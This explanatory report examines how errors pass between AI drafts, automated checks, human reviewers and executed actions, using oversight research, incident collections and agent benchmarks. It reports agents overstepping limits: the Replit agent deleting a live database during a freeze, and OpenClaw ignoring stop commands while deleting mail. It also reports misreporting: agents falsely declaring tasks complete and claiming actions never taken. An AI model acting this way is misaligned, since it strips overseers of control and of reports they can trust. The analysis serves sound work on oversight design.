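# Failures at the handoffs between AI output, checking, human judgment and action

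## From AI output to action: the four handoffs

Many organisations now let AI models draft work that people or other programs check, approve and carry out. For example, a model writes a reply to a customer or a block of code, a program or a person checks it, someone with authority approves it, and software sends or runs it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running commands or sending messages, towards a goal a user has set. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed agent systems in 26 fields, and 74% of them relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

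A handoff is a point where one stage of the workflow passes work to the next. The receiving stage has only what the earlier stage passed on, which is usually less than the earlier stage had. Incident records only partly show whether failures cluster at these points.

### One refund, stage by stage

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $90 kettle arrived cracked. An AI model reads the message and the order record, drafts a reply and proposes a full refund. A program checks the proposal against the shop's rules, an employee approves it, and a payment company returns the money. Weeks later, the shop may discover that it should not have paid.

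At the first handoff, the proposed refund goes from the AI to an automated check, meaning a program or model that tests an output without a person. The check needs the output's content in a form it can test. Given an order number and an amount, it can confirm that the order exists, that the refund does not exceed the price and that the return period is still open. The customer's sentence about the crack and the accompanying photograph tend to be lost here because no rule refers to them, so a refund for an intact kettle passes the same tests as a refund for a broken one.

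The employee is the reviewer, the person whose job is to judge an output or a proposed action before anyone uses it. The reviewer needs the evidence behind the output, which here includes the photograph, the earlier correspondence and a note that the warehouse has already posted a replacement. Often the reviewer gets only a conclusion. *Set up two-party approvals* describes how the payment company Stripe handles this step in its product. When an AI agent requests a refund with an access key that marks it as an agent, Stripe by default holds the refund and sends a request to a designated reviewer, who approves or denies it on a web page or a phone. The agent can attach a justification. The documentation's sample justification is "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen", which identifies the customer but gives no reason for the refund.

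The third handoff, from approval to action, has to pass on authority for one particular payment, and the limits of that authority are easy to lose. Stripe completes an approved refund automatically and keeps an unanswered request open for 14 days. If the shop sends a new kettle on day 3 and the reviewer approves the refund on day 12, the approval rests on facts that no longer hold. Approvals also widen over time, because a manager tired of approving refunds one by one would like to allow them all at once. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises against standing approvals for every future operation of a given type, because they in effect remove human oversight from all of them.

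The last handoff is from action to recovery, when the shop needs a way to undo a mistake. An action is reversible if it leaves intact what is needed to undo it, and a refund barely qualifies. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* says businesses have "a very short window" to cancel, after which they have to charge the customer again. Checkout.com, another payment company, doesn't allow cancellation. Its help page *Can a refund be canceled or voided?* says a reversal may be possible once the refund has cleared, and otherwise suggests a new charge to the same card. Overpayments are also slow to surface, because a customer who receives $90 too much has little reason to write again, whereas one whom the shop wrongly refuses probably will.

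### Why two checks catch less than their rates suggest

The shop has two chances to stop a bad refund before paying it, an automated check and a reviewer. A natural way to estimate their joint effect is to multiply their miss rates, the share of wrong refunds that each lets through. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 refunds in a month and gets 50 wrong. The automated check never rejects a correct refund and catches 80% of the wrong ones, so it stops 40 and lets 10 through. A reviewer who catches 70% of wrong refunds then stops 7 of those 10, and the shop pays the other 3. Multiplying the miss rates gives the same result, since 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and 6% of 50 is 3.

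The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer catches errors that passed the check as readily as any others. In general, the second number must be the reviewer's miss rate on errors the check has already missed. Suppose the ten errors passed the check because they look right, with a plausible amount, a valid order number and a tidy explanation. If the reviewer sees the same details and catches only 20% of the errors, 8 wrong refunds go out, and the combined miss rate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

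This can happen even when the reviewer's catch rate has been measured correctly. If the same employee reviewed all 50 wrong refunds without the check, they might catch 33 of the 40 that the check would have stopped and 2 of the 10 that it would have passed, for a total of 35 out of 50, or 70%. A manager who tested each stage separately would correctly measure catch rates of 80% for the check and 70% for the employee, and would expect 3 wrong refunds a month to get past both. The actual number would be 8, because the employee misses 8 of the 10 that the check passes.

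| | Reviewer's misses are independent of the check's | The same features fool both |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds that pass the check | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong refunds the reviewer stops | 7 | 2 |
| Wrong refunds paid | 3 | 8 |
| Share of the 50 errors stopped by either stage | 94% | 84% |
| Refunds the reviewer reads per error stopped | 137 | 480 |

Correlated misses are errors that get past two checks together more often than chance would predict. Researchers have measured them in the permission prompts of coding agents, and the problem is familiar from work that two people inspect in turn. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates that if inspectors each find 70% of faults and work fully independently, two will find 91% and three will find 97.3%. Cymek adds that, in practice, people doing the same task are rarely independent.

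One reason, as in the example, is that errors which survive a check can look convincing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automated checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault or misread the evidence. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". Because the researchers planted the defects, the experiment doesn't show how many such errors remain after a real check, but it supports the assumption that a reviewer's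 catch rate is lower for errors that a check has passed.

Reviewers also lose independence when they see the earlier verdict. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 of those (1.0%) got an independent check; in 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase, so a modest benefit is possible. Errors were less common when nurses double-checked without being required to, though they may have chosen those occasions and colleagues with some care.

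*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the second nurse work from the original order before looking at the first nurse's result. For the shop, this would mean showing the reviewer the customer's message and photograph before the model's proposal. This takes time and requires enough staff. In one neonatal unit that the paper reviews, the share of doses for which a second nurse checked the calculation fell from 79.3% to 4.7% after a re-education programme, mainly because no second nurse was free.

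Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. The idea comes largely from aviation research. It covers following bad advice, as when the employee approves the refund because the model proposed it. It also covers missing a problem because no machine flagged it, such as a duplicate refund that none of the shop's rules test for.

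An experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), *Lean back or lean in?*, isolates something close to the second kind. In it, 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot missed nothing in the first three quarters of the session, then missed five defects in the last quarter. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, against 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards and did so without rushing, so the problem would not have been visible in a log of their activity. Cymek and colleagues interpret the gap as social loafing, in which people put less effort into shared tasks, but automation bias would produce the same pattern and the design cannot separate the two.

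A second check still helps. In Cymek's experiments with simulated mammograms, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for less time than the first inspectors did, but the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. The reviewer in the invented example also stops 2 refunds that the program let through, although it would be a mistake to expect 7.

### Rare errors are harder to spot

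The automated check also makes errors rarer in the refunds the reviewer sees. Without it, 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, or 1 in 20. The check removes 40 of the wrong ones. That leaves 10 errors in 960 refunds, or 1 in 96, so a reviewer could approve refunds for days without seeing a wrong one.

Research on visual search has shown for two decades that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage-screening task, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites as the origin of the finding, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. Wrong refunds are roughly as rare after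 the check. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

The two settings differed in more than rarity, since one was a job and the other an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that people should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Their result also fits a larger body of work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to tell a target from a non-target did not reliably change, but they required more evidence before calling something a target. Their threshold shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and professionals were no less susceptible to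 this shift than novices.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the shop. The experiments used images, and a refund request is text and figures. They also mostly compare rare targets with targets that appear half the time, whereas wrong refunds were rare even before the check. Caruso and colleagues find that the shift grows with the gap in frequency, and by their estimated slope a drop from 5% to 1% would add only about 0.2 to the 1.8. If that holds, most of the harm is already present at 5%, and the check makes it somewhat worse. The pooled effect may also be too large. Small studies reported the biggest shifts, which suggests publication bias. The shift was also larger when people were told after every item whether they had been right, and reviewers at work seldom get that feedback.

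Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a visual search task to help people detect more rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one of them worked. Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but also produced more false alarms.

### Bainbridge and the job left to people

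Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the general problem in chemical plants and on flight decks before any of these experiments. The paper argues that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks. Much of this work is watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and people do both badly after long uneventful periods.

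On monitoring, Bainbridge relied on vigilance experiments published in 1950. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". People can click "Approve" just as inattentively. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time still depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. An employee who spent years answering complaints has a sense of what a dubious one looks like, but a successor who has only approved refunds may not.

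A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, the person can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

That is too strong for refunds, because an employee with the order history and ten minutes can usually settle a single case. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly either, since the employee has to decide on each request rather than watch a dial. But Evans and colleagues point out that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they must actively dismiss every item and can look for as long as they like. The loss of vigilance and the effect of rarity are therefore separate problems, and a reviewer can suffer from both. Volume is a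 further problem, because reading 960 refunds takes 16 hours at one minute each and 160 hours at ten minutes each. Checking them all properly would take up the staff time the shop bought the machine to save.

Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In the coding experiment, participants missed defects that were silent rather than obvious.

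Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to present-day agents. A person using an agent pursues their own goal while supervising the agent, and approves one request after another until they stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also argue that long use of such systems erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and the evidence for lasting loss of skill among people who supervise agents is still thin. The evidence for short-term effects is stronger, though much of it comes from hospital wards and laboratories, and less from offices where people approve what a language model has drafted.

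The cases follow the order of the workflow. They start with automated checks on software and proofs, move on to reviewers and approval prompts, and end with agents that changed live systems and efforts to undo those changes.

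## Where failures occur: 695 recorded incidents and two agent benchmarks

Public incident repositories collect press reports of AI systems going wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two of these repositories into 12 failure modes. The incidents are good evidence of how errors get through, but poor evidence of how often errors arise at handoffs rather than elsewhere. Two benchmarks that record every failure in a fixed set of tasks are more useful for measuring that.

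### How Wang and colleagues built the collection

They used the 17 June 2026 versions of AIAAIC, a repository of controversies over AI and automation with 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database, which had 1,505. To find incidents involving agents, they searched for the names of 98 agent products, the repositories' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in titles. After they removed duplicates, 950 candidates remained.

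The researchers then read the news reports behind each candidate and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not concern an agent in use and 52 involved no actual failure or harm. In the other 68, the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it, as in a dispute over training data. Two of the researchers separately screened the same 50 candidates. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

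Wang and colleagues sampled 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of all the relevant ones. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so these omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure modes.

To develop that list, they described 200 incidents in their own words, grouped the descriptions and revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. Two researchers then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the failure modes and was 0.95 for autonomy. Autonomy was low if a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent decided and acted while the person only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. Of the 695 incidents, 453 had low autonomy and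 242 had high autonomy.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does or reaches more than the user meant to delegate | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance: users can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Failure goes undetected before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
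| No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or return control to a person fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair: those affected can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |

The other six modes each occurred in 38 to 88 incidents. In the least common, users couldn't see what the agent was doing. In the most common of the six, they didn't know its role or that it was an AI. The counts for all 12 modes add up to 1,142, more than the 695 incidents, because one incident can involve several modes. Errors that went undetected include the invented references in a report Deloitte wrote for the Australian government and a reversed access check in software built with the coding tool Lovable.

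Lack of time to intervene is the failure mode most concentrated at high autonomy, appearing in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the others. For example, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. Boundary violations appear in 38% of incidents in both groups. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the two groups, because the counts reflect what people reported. Comparing the groups also partly compares old systems with new ones, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent.

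### Does deployment matter more than the model?

Wang and colleagues argue that how an organisation deploys an agent shapes a failure more than the model's competence does. By deployment they mean how much the agent does between points of human involvement, whether a person is involved before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo the effect. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, whereas an agent that could only report its findings would have given him a list.

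The mechanism is convincing, but the incidents can't establish its relative importance because none of them compares the same model on the same task in different deployments. Wang and colleagues propose that experiment for future evaluations. They also point out that all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but acknowledge that this is partly because they derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

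They give four reasons why common safeguards underperform. One is that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures without ruling any of them out. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a type of failure that occurs at both levels of autonomy may still be much rarer at one.

Adding an approval step creates another point that can fail. The agent may skip the step, the step may not cover the one operation that matters, or the reviewer may approve everything. An agent may also inherit the access of the person whose approval was supposed to restrain it, as Amazon's coding agent Kiro did.

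The third safeguard, testing the model's safety, typically uses attacks or dangerous requests, but many of the incidents involved neither. In one case, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

Finally, long use without incident leads people to supervise less and to leave old permissions in place. Before a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged, despite 13 warnings. Wang and colleagues object only to treating any one of these safeguards as sufficient.

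### Replit's deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his approval. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted a live database, according to Tom's Hardware. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

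The freeze was only an instruction, which nothing outside the model enforced, and the agent still had access that allowed it to delete production data. Wang and colleagues call a prohibition typed into a prompt "a request the agent weighs against others". Replit's main remedy was to narrow the agent's permission scope, the set of actions and systems that an access token or account allows. In a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". He also promised a mode for planning changes without putting live code at risk.

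Recovery nearly failed as well. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he restored the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he would have treated a recoverable deletion as permanent. He told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements. The agent also generated a widely quoted explanation that it had panicked after database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because the agent generated it after the event and was also wrong about the rollback.

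### OpenClaw and the ignored stop commands

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she pointed it at another inbox in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

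The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent software condenses the earlier part of a long session so the model can continue. Yue, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, said her instruction was lost at this point. She was less sure that this was the only cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

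Screenshots in Futurism's *Safety Last* show the agent proposing to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except for a list of messages to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything", and later "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting messages until she ran to the Mac mini and stopped the processes.

Yue's approval rule and stop commands both relied on the model to act on a chat message, while terminating the processes did not. An execution gate would also have worked independently of the model. It is software between an agent and the outside world that can block an action regardless of what the agent or the reviewer says. A gate that held every deletion until Yue pressed a button would have kept working after compaction removed her instruction.

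The accounts differ on how much she lost. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single press report, records only an attempt to delete emails. The agent used the word "trash", and mail services usually let people restore messages from a trash folder. It is therefore uncertain whether this incident involved a failure to repair the damage as well as a failure to stop the agent.

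### What incident reports can show about handoffs

The OpenClaw error began inside the agent's session, when compaction dropped an instruction. It caused damage at the handoff from approval to action, because nothing there checked whether Yue had agreed. The claim that failures cluster at handoffs could therefore mean that errors start there, or that errors from anywhere get through there.

Incident reports support the second reading much better than the first, but partly because of how they are selected. Wang and colleagues required an actual failure or harm, so their collection omits errors that a reviewer caught and corrected without consequence. In the incidents that remain, any existing checks failed to prevent the harm, and this would be true even if checks caught 99% of errors.

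Counting the incidents more carefully doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues use "handoff" only for returning control to a person, so their 42 cases of failed intervention or handoff are only part of the total in the broader sense used here. Adding errors that went undetected, came to light too late or could not be repaired brings the count to 296. Because one incident can involve several failure modes, that count could represent anywhere from 152 to 296 distinct incidents, or 22% to 43% of the collection. This range includes cases with no real workflow, such as companion chatbots that continued sexual advances after users refused them, and leaves out some cases in which an agent merely had too much access.

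To tell whether failures cluster at handoffs, we would need to know how often work crosses a handoff safely and how often it goes wrong between handoffs. Neither repository records these frequencies, whether a checkpoint existed, or how many actions the agent took after the last human input.

The study excluded 68 incidents because the failure didn't arise in interaction, but these are too few to change the overall picture much. Unreported incidents are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues warn that the repositories may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear. Yue's job made her mishap newsworthy, and her post about it had nearly 10 million views when Fortune (2026) covered it. If an accountant had lost the same emails, the incident would probably not be in either repository.

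### EngiWorld: work declared complete that fails its checks

Benchmarks avoid the reporting problem because researchers see every run. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as agents in professional engineering software, using the same 306 tasks for each, such as designing an enclosure for a circuit board. Verification programs then reopened the submitted files and checked properties such as dimensions and electrical connections. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6.

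Gao and colleagues grouped the failed runs by how they ended. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's, the agent declared the task complete although the files did not meet the requirements. One agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash had cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. Weaker models more often used up the steps allowed for each task.

A false declaration of completion matters at the handoff from output to check because a recipient who trusts it may skip the check. Each percentage is a share of one model's failures and rises when other kinds of failure become rarer, so a higher percentage for a stronger model does not necessarily mean that it makes more false declarations.

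| Model | Failed runs | Failures that ended in declared completion | Share of failures | Estimated share of declared completions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 186 | 162 | 87% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 167 | 124 | 74% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 230 | 126 | 55% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 224 | 90 | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 224 | 87 | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 254 | 68 | 27% | 57% |
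| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 221 | 55 | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 made almost the same number of false declarations, 124 and 126. These were a larger share of Opus 5's failures because it failed in other ways only 43 times, compared with 104 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most false declarations.

The last column shows how often "complete" is wrong, which is closer to what a reviewer needs to know. The calculation uses the published counts and assumes that every run scoring above zero ended with a declaration of "complete". If some didn't, the true figures are higher. By this measure, Opus 5's declarations were more reliable than Kimi K3's, although false declarations made up a larger share of Opus 5's failures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has the lowest figure partly because, on tasks with a graphical interface, it usually ran out of turns before it could declare the task complete.

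EngiWorld also tests handoffs between programs. On tasks that required passing files through several applications, 6 of 168 runs succeeded. Four of these tasks also had a version with the same engineering target that let the agent choose its software. All 28 runs of these four tasks failed when the sequence of applications was prescribed, while 13 of 28 succeeded when the agent could choose.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the handoffs are the main obstacle. Their comparison of the prescribed and free versions probably exaggerates the effect of handoffs, because the prescribed version required 18 files and the free version only one. In one prescribed run, Gemini 3.7 Flash failed because its log was 478 bytes long and the minimum was 500. They also examined four failed multi-program runs in detail. Two failed in a transfer between programs. In one of these, a drawing lost its scale on import,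 and in the other, a table had the wrong column name. The remaining two runs failed inside a single program.

Of the 24 multi-program tasks, 22 (92%) were solved by no model, compared with 68 of the 175 single-program tasks (39%). Failure was therefore much more likely when work had to cross between programs, but more of the unsolved tasks involved only one program because the benchmark contains many more of those. The multi-program tasks also took about twice as many turns, so some of their difficulty may come from length.

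### PatientAgentBench: skipped confirmations and unverified results

The other benchmark, *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), is an Amazon project that tested ten models on the same 1,200 scenarios with simulated patients. In these scenarios, an agent might book an appointment, request a prescription refill or message a doctor. Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, read each conversation along with a log of the agent's actions. They scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with 3 as the pass mark.

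On workflow accuracy, the weakest model passed 58% of conversations and the four leading models passed 97% or 98%. The weakest agents sometimes reported bookings or refills they had never carried out. The stronger agents still sometimes skipped confirmations or failed to verify tool results. Some agents repeatedly told patients their appointment was on July 2 when the system had booked July 3. All the agents had standing instructions to confirm important actions first, so a skipped confirmation is a milder version of what happened at Replit.

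These faults occur at handoffs, either between approval and action or when an agent reports a result back. They make up most of the leading models' remaining failures because those models almost never invent actions. The leading models fail in only 2% to 3% of the 1,200 conversations, or 24 to 36, compared with about 500 for the weakest model.

On these tasks, the leading models failed several times more often at triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care and from whom) than at workflow accuracy. Their triage pass rates were 76% to 88%, which leaves roughly 140 to 290 failed conversations per model. They usually failed by acting on a request, such as a refill, without asking enough about the patient's condition, which is an error of judgment within the agent's own stage of work. Both failure counts may be too high, because the scoring models were stricter than clinicians on both dimensions.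 But the scoring models were slightly stricter on workflow than on triage, so this doesn't explain why triage came out worse.

PatientAgentBench also gives some evidence on whether deployment matters more than the model. Overall scores ranged from 3.10 to 4.25 across models given the same tools and instructions. When Vatanparvar and colleagues redesigned the instructions and context but kept the same model, the score rose by 0.21. One redesign is a small sample, but the model clearly has a large effect on how often an agent errs. Deployment has more influence on how much damage an error can do, since a model can't delete a production database without access to it.

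## Software tests and formal proofs: what a passed check leaves unchecked

Programmers tested their code automatically long before coding agents existed, so the handoff from output to check is better developed in software than in most other fields. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the code on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one. An agent's code often has to pass such a suite before anyone reads it.

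Suppose the shop from the refund example accepts returns within 30 days, and a model writes the function that decides whether a return is in time. One test checks that the function accepts a return on day 10, and another checks that it rejects one on day 45. If the model wrote "fewer than 30 days" where the shop meant "30 days or fewer", both tests pass, and the shop wrongly turns away every customer who writes on day 30.

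A pass shows that the code gave the expected results for the inputs in the tests, on the machine that ran them. It gives no direct evidence about day 30 or anything else the tests don't cover, such as whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. The expected results can also be wrong. If the model writes the tests after writing the function, it may add one for day 30 with a refusal as the expected result. The suite then makes the error harder to remove, because a programmer who corrects the function will see a test fail.

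### Passing code that maintainers would refuse

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on a real issue that people have since fixed. The model receives the issue description and the code from before the fix, and writes a change, called a patch. Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the issue and whether what worked before still works.

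METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench's tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR, which evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told which patches came from AI, and accepted each one or requested changes. The acceptance rates for test-passing code are based on 265 patches, between 30 and 63 per model.

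Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore reports the models' results as a share of that figure, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

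The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches had poor code quality, which the benchmark's tests were not designed to measure. For example, they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue. The tests are meant to catch both of these faults, so if the maintainers were right about them, the tests missed real errors. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Most of the additional passes from Claude 4 Opus had poor code quality, which Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved.

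The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems. The maintainers also had to judge the code without running it, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally demand. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the finding that maintainers would refuse half is not an estimate for current agents, but it does show that a pass rate can be far from the rate at which a project would use the code.

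### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which the company chose because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

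The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one implementation. In a problem from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not mention. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes a missing root of an equation, but its tests come from a change that fixed three issues. Models often fixed the issue described and failed the tests for the other two.

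OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the 500 are flawed even if all the unaudited ones are sound. METR found a much smaller problem when maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The two results are compatible because METR's sample was small and not random, and a test that could reject a good patch will also reject many bad ones.

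A model may also pass because it has memorised the answer. The benchmark's problems come from public code, which developers use as training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as described. One of these required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not specify. The model's reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. A company testing an agent on its own private code faces less risk from memorised answers, but it can easily write a test that accepts only one way of solving a problem.

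### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standard

One response is to build the maintainers' standards into the check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that does this. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also specified which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any such fault scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the remaining criteria it meets, and some count for more than others.

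One task shows why ordinary tests aren't enough. The task was to write a helper function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical to that of the version the maintainer wanted, so no test of the program's current output can distinguish the two. But if someone later changes where the helper sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new destination. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge the code.

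Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than the previous version. All six models in its published comparison of the two versions scored lower on the new one, some by much more than others.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
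| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

The gap between the best and worst models was less than 8 points on version 1.1 and is almost 22 on version 2.0. A team choosing between these models by their 1.1 scores would have thought the choice mattered little. The comparison can't show how much of the drop in scores comes from the stricter standard, because the reference solutions in version 2.0 also change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code. The scores also don't measure the share of patches a maintainer would merge, since a patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for style.

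### Lovable's inverted access check

The service Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions, for customers who often can't read the resulting code. Wang and colleagues say that more than 170 applications shipped with an access check that Lovable's agent had written backwards, but this appears to merge two separate discoveries. The backwards check was in one application, and the figure of 170 comes from an earlier scan that found a different fault.

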